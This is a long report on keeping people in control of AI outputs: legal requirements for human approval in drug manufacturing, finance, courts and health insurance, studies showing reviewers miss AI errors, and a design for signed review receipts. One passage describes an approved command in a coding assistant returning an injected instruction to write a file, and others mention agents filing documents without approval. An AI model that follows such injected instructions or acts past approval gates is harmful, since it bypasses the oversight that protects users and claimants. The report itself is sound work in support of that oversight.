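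Part 11 relies on deterrence rather than testing whether the signer read anything. It requires written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures.

### The EU's draft annex on AI in drug manufacturing

The EU published a draft Annex 22 to its guide on good manufacturing practice (GMP) in July 2025. The draft would bar generative AI and large language models from critical manufacturing uses, even if a person reviews the results. For uses without a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would make qualified staff responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

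The final text of the annex may drop the ban. Many respondents to the consultation wanted a risk-based approach instead, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026). GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 while it reassessed the point. The software vendor Scilife says the target for sending a final text to the European Commission is the last quarter of 2026, with no confirmed date for adoption. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a vendor guide updated on 19 October, still treats the annex as a consultation draft. A manufacturer should plan for both outcomes, since a review system is useless for an application that the final text prohibits.

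### Advertising by US brokerage firms

FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms, requires a registered principal to approve each "retail communication" before the firm uses it. A registered principal is a supervisor who has met FINRA's qualifications for the role. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a retail communication is written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. If a firm uses AI to write a newsletter recommending a fund to 5,000 customers, a principal must approve it first. If the firm sends the same text to only ten customers, it counts as correspondence, which the firm may supervise more flexibly. The rule also exempts posts in interactive online forums and material that neither makes a financial recommendation nor promotes the firm's products.

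The firm must keep a copy of the communication, the dates of its first and last use, the name of the principal who approved it and the date of approval. If no principal approved it before use, the record must name whoever prepared or distributed it. This record is close to a review receipt, but the rule does not require a digest or digital signature to tie the approval to the stored copy.

FINRA has punished firms for skipping the approval. In 2024 it fined M1 Finance $850,000 over a programme that paid social media influencers to promote the firm. Some of the posts were misleading, and nobody at the firm had reviewed or approved them before use. People wrote those posts, but the rule would apply equally to promotional posts from an AI system.

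A principal's approval does not guarantee that the content complies. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) covers 172,898 retail communications that firms filed with FINRA after first use between 2023 and 2025. FINRA's staff found 10% of them noncompliant. Because a principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, roughly 17,000 noncompliant pieces should each have had a named approver. New firms did much worse, with 889 of their 1,295 first-year filings noncompliant. Firms file only certain kinds of material, so these rates may not hold for everything that principals approve.

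In the same July notice, FINRA proposed to stop requiring approval of every retail communication, citing the speed and volume of AI-generated material as one reason. Each firm would write procedures to determine which categories need a principal's approval, considering factors such as the product's complexity and the writer's qualifications. A firm that released some material without review would have to train its staff, monitor compliance and keep evidence that it followed its procedures.

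Under this proposal, a firm might be able to show that it had a sensible policy but be unable to name anyone who read a particular advertisement. In *Comment on Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Collins broadly supports the change but asks how firms should document risk-based supervision in practice. The noncompliance figures aren't enough to judge whether the change is wise, because they don't include the bad drafts that principals stopped.

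Comments closed on 11 September, and the approval requirement still stands. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved an amendment to Rule 2210 in October, but it concerns projections of investment performance, according to Almazora (2026) in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*.

FINRA's *GenAI*, the guidance for 2026, suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people review outputs and check regularly for errors and bias. It also lists AI agents that act without human validation among the risks. A firm that follows all these suggestions for supervising an AI tool still needs a principal's approval for each newsletter.

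### Court filings and the lawyer's signature

Courts have long required a named person to take responsibility for each filing. In California, at least one attorney of record must sign every pleading in their own name, or the party must sign if it has no lawyer. The court strikes an unsigned paper unless the signature is promptly added. A lawyer who presents the paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are warranted and its factual claims have or are likely to have support. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets much the same requirements.

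Some judges added a separate certificate for AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers to certify either that they wouldn't use generative AI to draft filings or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. They had to file it with their notice of appearance, near the start of their involvement in a case. Lawyers were therefore making a promise about briefs they mostly hadn't written yet, so the certificate couldn't serve as evidence that anyone had checked a particular brief.

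Courts have punished lawyers who signed filings without checking them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his own draft and hadn't read the result before filing it. The court emphasized that lawyers should personally read and verify what they cite, according to Shu Firm's *California's SB 574*.

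In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without verifying them. The other two had their names on the motions but hadn't checked the additions. A document with several names on it can look better reviewed than it is if each person assumes someone else checked it.

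California wrote the duty into statute with SB 574, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids attorneys from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Attorneys who use it for assistance must take reasonable steps to verify its outputs and correct errors, and must disclose its use to the court for every document they submit there. The law also restricts what confidential information attorneys may enter and bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

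Another provision bars court filings from containing a citation, from any source, that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". Carolino reports that the law firm Holland & Knight points out that this includes citations from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief.

An earlier version of the bill followed *Noland* more closely. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* shows that a late amendment changed "personally read and verified" to "personally verified", and "the attorney" to "an attorney". A team can therefore assign the citations to one of its responsible lawyers, who need not be the signer. Removing "read" may matter less in practice. Holland & Knight suggests that reasonable verification may include confirming that a case supports the point it is cited for, and that is hard to do without reading at least part of the case.

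The statute doesn't require a record of the verification, but a lawyer who expects to be challenged should make one, such as a list showing who opened each authority, when, and which version of the brief cited it. If a court finds a violation, it can impose a penalty limited to what is needed to deter violations, and it will normally hold the law firm jointly responsible. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. The citation rule is in a section of the code that doesn't apply to discovery motions, but the general duty to verify AI outputs has no such exception.

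The State Bar's guidance comes closer to requiring approval before delivery. The committee text in State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3* has attorneys ensure that no document reaches a court without attorney review and approval. It responds to hallucinations and to AI agents that could file documents autonomously. According to Daily Journal's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (2026), the updated guidance replaces the 2023 version, while related changes to the comments on the professional conduct rules were still proposals in the spring. A firm that gives an agent access to an electronic filing account should block submission until a lawyer has approved the exact document.

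### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, with physician review decreasing in stages. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

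A delivery gate would fit only the first stage. From patient 101 onward, the physician's receipt will have a later timestamp than the prescription, and most patients after the 500th may have no receipt. An auditor needs to know which stage applied to a prescription before treating a missing approval as a failure.

A hundred patients is also a fairly small test. If the system makes a serious error for 3% of patients, the chance that it makes none in the first 100 is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A first stage with no serious errors would therefore only suggest that the error rate is below roughly 3%, and only if the physician catches every serious error. This may be acceptable for a short list of acne creams, but it would be a poor basis for releasing riskier drugs without prior approval.

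### Who may refuse a health claim

In California, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, added that an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. When the insurer notifies the provider of a refusal in writing, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

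The required reviewer varies between rules, which affects the design of a review system. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. For Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people, federal rules require a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise to review a medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it.

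Texas goes further with SB 815, in force since September 2025. It bars the companies and staff who review claims for medical necessity from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly" with an automated decision system. The definition also covers systems that only suggest or recommend a decision. The law still permits using these systems for administrative support and fraud detection.

A licensed professional can approve an output without reviewing it. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed off denials in batches without opening patient files. Software had flagged the claims because the test didn't match an approved diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna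 disputed the account and said the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed. Each denial had a doctor's name attached, so the problem was visible in the review times but would not have been in a record of names alone.

### Applying the claims rules to the insurer

Suppose the insurer sells policies in all three states. It first has to separate its 400 daily letters by the reason for refusal. A letter that refuses a scan as medically unnecessary falls under the clinician rules. A letter that refuses it because the policy excludes that type of scan may not, although the insurer's own rules require a physician's approval. The AI system shouldn't be the only judge of which reason applies, because the insurer wouldn't apply the legal requirement to a medical refusal mislabelled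 as an exclusion.

For the medical-necessity letters in California, the physician has to make the decision, not merely approve the wording. The receipt should therefore record that the physician determined the treatment was not medically necessary after considering the provider's recommendation and the patient's records. The insurer also needs to match reviewers to clinical issues and keep evidence of their qualifications, because a physician who is competent to judge a letter about heart scans may not be competent to judge one about speech therapy for a child. In Arizona the reviewer must be the medical director, so another physician's signature wouldn't be enough.

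Because the letter must name the professional, the insurer's software has to assign the physician and insert the physician's name and telephone number before presenting the finished letter for signature. If the software inserts these details after the physician signs, the letter no longer matches the receipt.

The insurer also cannot safely leave a letter unsigned. California generally gives health plans five business days to decide a routine request for advance approval of care, and 72 hours when the patient faces a serious and imminent threat to their health. If the only qualified physician is on holiday, a gate that holds a refusal until they return may delay the decision unlawfully, even though it prevents an unauthorised denial.

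In Texas, even a physician's approval might not make the letters lawful, because the insurer's system proposes the refusal, which looks very much like recommending an adverse determination. The insurer should get legal advice on whether it may use the system for Texas refusals before paying for a review process.

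## Choosing what goes to reviewers and organising the review

Once the insurer has set aside the letters that a law reserves for a physician, it can decide how much of the rest to review. Most of the remaining letters are about policy exclusions and go to a physician only under the insurer's own rule, which it can change.

### Reviewing every letter

If physicians review every letter, each one gets a receipt, the delivery gate needs only one rule, and nobody has to explain later why a particular letter went out unread. The drawback is the time this takes physicians.

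If a proper review takes 6 minutes, the 400 daily letters take 40 hours. If each physician works 7 hours a day, the insurer needs six of them, because one alone would have only 63 seconds for each letter. Together the six have only 2 hours to spare each day, so if one is ill, about 50 letters have to wait.

Six minutes is not much time for a physician to check a refusal. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note, and a physician checking a refusal also has to read the claim file. Bad drafts add to the time, a problem that Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes in connection with a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians.

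If 5% of the 400 letters are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, the physicians stop 12 of the 20 wrong letters and 8 leave with a valid receipt. Both rates are assumptions, and the true ones could easily be worse. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients were unsafe if nobody edited them. GPT-4 is an old model and the task was different, but at 7% the insurer would have 28 wrong letters a day and would send 11 of them.

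On the original assumptions, physicians review about 33 letters to stop one that contains an error, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. That is a reasonable amount of time to stop an error that would have denied someone a heart scan, but a lot to catch a wrong reference number.

### Thresholds, samples and track records

Suppose 100 of the 400 letters are exclusion letters that no law reserves for a physician. At the assumed rates, 5 of them are wrong each day. The insurer could review all 100, only those above a risk threshold, or a random sample. For the threshold option, the table also assumes that a risk score flags 30 letters, including 3 of the 5 wrong ones.

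| What the physicians review | Hours a day | Wrong letters stopped | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 letters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| The 30 letters that the score flags | 3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 letters chosen at random | 1 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

Reviewing only the flagged letters stops twice as many wrong letters per hour as reviewing everything, but only if the score is as good at finding them as assumed. If it did no better than chance, the 30 flagged letters would contain 1.5 wrong ones and the physicians would stop 0.9. To find out how well the score works, the insurer also has to review some of the letters that weren't flagged.

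A random sample does little to protect claimants, since most wrong letters never reach a physician. It is much more useful for measuring the error rate. Over 20 working days the physicians would see 200 letters, about 10 of them wrong, and find about 6. The insurer would then observe an error rate of 3%, though the real rate is higher because reviewers miss some errors. Random selection can also reveal kinds of error that nobody thought of when designing the score. It would be sensible to review all 30 flagged letters and a random 7 of the other 70, which takes 3.7 hours.

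The remaining option is to start by reviewing everything and review less as a good record builds up, as Utah's acne pilot does in stages. This suits a new system whose error rate is unknown. However, a clean record can come from accurate outputs or from inattentive reviewers. If reviewers find no errors in 300 letters, a standard rule of thumb puts the rate of errors they can detect below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The actual error rate could be as high as 1.7% if they catch only 60% of errors, or 3% if they catch a third.

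A record also goes out of date. It covers a particular model, set of instructions and mix of cases, so the insurer should return to fuller review when there is a new model version or a new insurance product.

The insurer should record whichever rule it chooses and the letters it exempts, so that an auditor can tell exempt letters from those that got past the gate by mistake.

### Which outputs need approval before they take effect

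Setting a risk threshold requires deciding what makes an output risky. The most detailed official advice on this comes from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The voluntary framework covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over several steps. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of everything agents do impractical at scale, and recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything above a limit the user has set. These criteria overlap with five tests a deployer can apply to any output: irreversibility, size, uncertainty, novelty and lack of authority.

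IMDA counts sending a communication as irreversible, along with making a payment or permanently deleting data. Taken literally, that covers all 400 letters, so it doesn't help the insurer choose which ones to send to reviewers. It is more useful to ask whether the insurer can undo the harm. It can pay for a course of physiotherapy a month late, but it may not be able to make up for a month's delay in finding a tumour.

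When an insurer uses a threshold to choose which claims physicians review, the threshold should depend on what the claimant stands to lose. If it depends on the price of the treatment, physicians will see every expensive scan and none of the cheap drugs that a patient can't do without.

Uncertainty is harder to judge. The framework suggests showing reviewers a confidence score, which could also decide which outputs they see. The insurer shouldn't rely on that score alone, because a model can be confidently wrong. Missing documents in the claim file and disagreement between several different models checking the same letter are also good signs of a problem.

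The framework's example of novelty is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. For the insurer, novelty would be a rare treatment, a recently changed policy clause, or any letter in the first weeks after a model update.

A reviewer who can check an output's accuracy may not have the authority to approve it. For example, a letter might interpret an exclusion in a way the insurer has never adopted. A physician's approval isn't enough in that case, because someone responsible for the policy has to decide whether the interpretation is reasonable. IMDA also advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. Sometimes a person can grant the authority in advance. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in one of the framework's case studies, the human resources director authorises each monthly payroll run with a maximum total, and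 the system blocks anything the agent attempts outside those terms.

An output that clearly fails one test should go to a reviewer even if it does well on the others. If the insurer averages the tests into one score, an output that could cause irreversible harm might not be reviewed because the claim is small and familiar.

### Sorting work into tiers

Another case study in the framework illustrates this sorting. Dayos, a Singapore-based software company, replaced its internal IT help system with an AI agent. Beforehand, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

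About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier. For these, the agent proposes a fix and the employee who asked for help confirms it. No engineer is involved, but a reviewer audits a cross-section of these cases every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairs to a failed connection between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and a qualified engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos assigned requests to the right tiers.

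The top tier, in which a person does the work from the start, is easy to forget. The deployer can use it when an output is too risky to send without review and reviewers can't check it reliably.

Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, asks for approval before it edits files. That approval lasts for the session, while approval for a type of system command can be permanent within a project. This saves users from repeatedly approving the same thing, but a user who approves a type of command hasn't reviewed any particular command. The framework describes an approved command for fetching documentation that later comes back with an extra instruction to write a file, at which point CodeBuddy can ask again. A deployer may give standing permissions like these, but it shouldn't count them as reviews or issue review receipts for them.

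### US federal guidance

The US government leaves more to the deployer. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) binds federal agencies but not private companies. Agencies must apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI, in proportion to the risk, and must stop using a system if they can't properly mitigate its risks.

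Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says* summarises those practices. They include human oversight "commensurate with the risks the use case presents", training for the people who use the outputs, and periodic human review of how the system performs. An agency could satisfy the periodic review practice with quarterly checks, without approving individual outputs. The memo also addresses AI that only informs or influences a decision, so an agency can't assume that the practices stop applying once a suitable person makes the final decision, as a business can under California's privacy regulations.

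NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight and decide who is responsible for what. It doesn't specify which outputs need approval, so a deployer can cite it as a reason to have a written selection rule, but not as support for any particular rule.

### Whether reviewers catch AI errors

All of these schemes assume that a reviewer who receives a bad output will notice the problem. In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and asked them to edit the replies before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one physician dealt with all four.

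The errors weren't all subtle. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only 5 of the 20 physicians flagged it. The other errors were a misspelt medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines and a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

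Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited a draft and still left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked a draft's substance.

The study was small and simulated, and the physicians didn't write any replies from scratch, so it can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made on their own. It may also overestimate how many errors the insurer's physicians would catch. More than a fifth of the study's drafts contained errors, while the insurer's assumed rate is one in 20. Biro and colleagues suspected that a run of good drafts made the physicians less vigilant, and the insurer's physicians would see longer runs. If they caught only a third of the wrong letters,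 13 would go out each day instead of 8.

Training physicians in AI doesn't seem to solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious mistakes into the suggestions for one group, while the other group's suggestions were free of errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians with flawed suggestions did worse than they would have with none.

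Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

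The radiologists believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and few hospitals would buy a system with that error rate. The figures may therefore not carry over to real clinics. Still, ten correct answers seem to have been enough to win the radiologists' trust, which is a concern for any deployer that plans to relax its review after a good start.

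Review can work well with other material. *For the record* reports that review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because reviewers can check a transcript against what was said, whereas they have to work out the right diagnosis themselves. The review adds that omissions, like the missing law in the Florida petition, may be particularly hard to spot.

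### When the volume of work doubles

The physicians in these experiments had a fixed and fairly small number of cases, but deployers usually adopt AI to produce more. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told its engineers to double their output with AI. They tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts them.

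The developers reached the target after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

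The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month. Almost all the additional work went into approvals without comment, which roughly doubled. Such an approval isn't necessarily careless, since some changes need no comment. But it seems unlikely that reviewers happened to receive twice as many of those changes.

None of this led to an obvious drop in quality. He and colleagues found that reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. But reverts count only problems that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. He and colleagues also estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, and that their share fell because all pull requests grew faster, by 1.8 times. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse but that they can't rule out slower harm, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

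The insurer would face the same problem if it judged its letters by how many refusals it overturns on appeal, because that figure leaves out claimants who are wrongly refused and don't appeal.

This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and unusual pressure to use them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with public AI code and reports less dramatic results. The rate of human review for pull requests with no sign of AI stayed at about 80% from early 2024. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently the most heavily automated contributors, the rate fell from around 50% to below 30%. The people who produce a great many AI outputs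 may be a greater danger than AI outputs in general, so a deployer could look for those people first.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside their output targets, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The insurer could simply limit each physician to 70 letters a day, which is 7 hours at 6 minutes each. If more arrive, it can hire someone or narrow its selection rule for exclusion letters. Without a limit, physicians would probably start spending less time on each letter, perhaps 4 minutes instead of 6.

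### What the reviewer sees and does

Interface design is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. One group saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgments by three models from different families. The other group saw only the recommendations.

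The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. They got both warnings together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The insurer could try something similar by having other models rate each letter against the claim file. It should check whether physicians stop reading the letters that get a green light. The models may also all make the same mistake if the file lacks a document.

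In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions led radiologists away from ratings that most of them would otherwise have got right. That is a reason to have the physician record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's letter, in addition to the evidence this would produce in Colorado. But none of these experiments tested that order. If the extra step added 2 minutes to each letter, the daily work would rise from 40 hours to about 53, and the insurer would need eight physicians instead of six. The insurer might reserve the step for letters that do badly on the five tests.

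Putting source material beside the output takes less work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If a letter says that the policy excludes a scan, the physician should see the policy clause next to that sentence, along with the relevant page of the medical record. An explanation written by the AI is a poor substitute, because the same review found that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

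IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and not giving people long logs or raw data. That works well for the top of the screen, but the physician still needs to be able to open the original documents from there.

Sources next to each sentence help the physician check only what is in the letter. To catch omissions, the physician also needs a checklist that doesn't come from the draft. For an exclusion letter, the checklist might include whether the clause has an exception for emergencies and whether the treating doctor sent a supporting letter. Someone who knows the policies should write it, because an AI that missed the exception when drafting the letter could miss it again when writing the checklist.

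For high-risk actions, the framework suggests requiring a written justification before the person approves or rejects. If the form only provides a blank box, many people will probably write "reviewed, fine". The insurer would do better to ask for the fact that decided the case, such as the clause number or a test result, which the physician has to find in the file. It should ask for this with approvals as well as rejections, because if only rejections need a reason, approving becomes the easy way to get through the queue.

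A second reviewer takes the most time of these measures. If a second physician independently caught 60% of the 8 wrong letters that the first one missed, about 3 would still go out each day, and the review would take nearly 40 more hours. But reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Fifteen of Biro's 20 physicians failed to flag the child's ketoacidosis, so two of them picked at random would both have missed it 55% of the time. The second reviewer is more likely to catch further errors if they don't see the first one's decision and have different expertise. An exclusion letter, for example, could go to a physician and a specialist in the policy wording.

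## Writing the review receipt

Once the insurer knows which letters a physician must approve, it has to decide what the physician signs. The minimal receipt described earlier recorded the reviewer, the decision, the time and the letter's digest. That is enough to detect an altered letter, but an approved letter could still be sent to the wrong claimant, or sent after the claimant's doctor has submitted new evidence.

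Suppose a physician in California reviews the AI's letter on claim A-17, which refuses a heart scan as medically unnecessary. She corrects a date and approves the letter. A fuller receipt could look like this, with the digests shortened:

```
{
  "letter":      "sha256:7c1e...",
  "attachments": ["sha256:02b9...", "sha256:e5f4..."],
  "ai_draft":    "sha256:91ad...",
  "model":       "claims-drafter 4.2, prompt 31",
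  "inputs":      "sha256:c83a...",
  "reviewer":    "physician-0381",
  "role":        "licensed physician, cardiology",
  "decision":    "scan not medically necessary; send letter",
  "reason":      "normal stress test, claim file p. 14",
  "policy":      "medical-refusals v7, sha256:5d20...",
  "recipient":   "sha256:aa47...",
  "signed_at":   "2026-12-03T18:42:07Z",
  "expires_at":  "2026-12-04T06:00:00Z",
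  "nonce":       "Q7vT..."
}
```

Her signature covers the canonical form of the whole record. Each field prevents a particular attack or mistake:

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| `letter` | Someone changes the letter after the approval |
| `attachments` | The letter goes out with another claimant's medical record |
| `ai_draft` | Nobody can tell what the physician changed |
| `model` | The insurer finds a fault in one model version but can't find the letters it drafted |
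| `inputs` | Nobody can show which documents the claim file contained at the time |
| `reviewer` | The approval comes from a shared account, and no one answers for it |
| `role` | A physician approves a letter outside their field or authority |
| `decision` | Someone presents an approval of the wording as a medical decision |
| `reason` | The approval leaves no trace of the fact that decided the case |
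| `policy` | The insurer rewrites its rules and claims the review followed the new ones |
| `recipient` | The right letter goes to the wrong address |
| `signed_at` | Nobody can tell whether the approval came before delivery |
| `expires_at` | Someone uses an old approval after the facts have changed |
| `nonce` | One approval releases the same output twice |

The letter contains the claimant's address, but the address on the envelope or email often comes from a separate database. If someone edits that database after approval, the letter's digest still matches. The `recipient` field should therefore cover the address that the mail software will use.

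The expiry time has to fit the insurer's working day, so here it is 10 p.m. in California, after the evening print run. An expiry of 15 minutes, which Schrock uses in an example about a $2.4 million wire transfer, would block any letter that waits longer for the printer. An expiry of two weeks would allow the letter to go out after the claimant's cardiologist had sent new test results.

The nonce is a random value that appears in only one receipt. It prevents duplicate deliveries only if the gate records which nonces it has already accepted. A duplicate of an approved bank transfer would move the money twice, which is more serious than the confusion a duplicate refusal letter would cause a claimant.

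The model reference needs more than a product name, because the developer may update the model and the insurer may change the prompt. In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) propose a similar record for AI-assisted research papers. Their sample card lists the model, its settings and a SHA-256 digest of the input bundle. They warn that rerunning the model may not produce the same text, so the insurer can't rely on these references to recreate a lost draft and has to keep the draft itself. Their card covers human oversight in one sentence, saying that the authors verified all interpretations, claims and references. A receipt would also record who checked them and when.

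### The EMILIA draft

The most detailed published format for such a record appears to be the authorization receipt of the EMILIA Protocol, which Schrock defines in the Internet-Draft mentioned earlier. The latest revision seems to be number 12, which was published on 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027. The draft is labeled "Standards Track", but this only indicates the author's intention. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, hasn't adopted the draft.

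The format is still changing. Revision 11, published a week before revision 12, added a field for the system that should check the approval. Revision 10 mentioned this field in its abstract but left it out of its example. Revision 11 also defined the "authorization bundle", the set of signed records that a gate checks before acting. Schrock reports one reference verifier for bundles, with 27 test cases. A separately written verifier passed 164 tests in July, before the bundle format existed. A deployer that adopts the format should record which revision it follows.

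Schrock designed the format for AI agents that take risky actions, such as releasing payments, and requires deployers to reserve it for high-risk, infrequent actions. The insurer's four hundred letters a day are too frequent to meet that requirement, so it would be using the format for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The format can still tie each approval to the right letter.

The word "receipt" also has a narrower meaning in the draft. A "trust receipt" exists only after the system has used the approval, and it includes a record of that use. The insurer's review receipt is closer to the bundle.

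### Turning a letter into an action

The draft's basic unit is the action object, a JSON document that describes one proposed operation in full. For a wire transfer, it includes the amount, the currency and the beneficiary. A letter is too long for this, so the insurer can put the letter's digest in the object instead:

```
{
  "ep_version": "1.0",
  "action_type": "letter.send",
  "target": { "system": "mail.insurer.example",
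              "resource": "claim/A-17/letter" },
  "parameters": { "letter": "sha256:7c1e...",
                  "attachments": ["sha256:02b9...",
                                  "sha256:e5f4..."],
                  "recipient": "sha256:aa47...",
                  "review_note": "sha256:3f60..." },
  "initiator": "ep:entity:claims-drafter",
  "policy_id": "ep:policy:medical-refusals@v7",
  "requested_at": "2026-12-03T18:41:50Z"
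}
```

The software writes this object in canonical form and computes its SHA-256 digest, which the draft calls the action hash.

Canonical JSON still leaves room for mistakes. If an object contains `recipient` twice with different values, some programs read the first value and others the last, so the physician's screen could show one address while the mail software used another. Schrock requires software to reject duplicate names and numbers that aren't integers, so an amount such as 2400000.00 has to be text. Canonicalization also doesn't standardize time formats. "18:42Z" and "10:42-08:00" are the same moment but different text, so the insurer should use one format throughout.

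The physician doesn't sign the action hash directly. The software puts it in another record, the authorization context, together with the policy's digest, the physician's identifier, a nonce and the start and expiry times. She signs the digest of that context:

```
a = SHA-256(canonical form of the action object)
c = SHA-256(canonical form of the context, which contains a)
s = sign(private key, c)
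```

If someone alters the letter and updates its digest in the action object to match, *a* changes, so *c* changes and the signature no longer verifies.

The context also names an "audience", which is the system that will check the approval, not the person who gets the letter. A gate that checks this field will refuse an approval signed for the insurer's test system.

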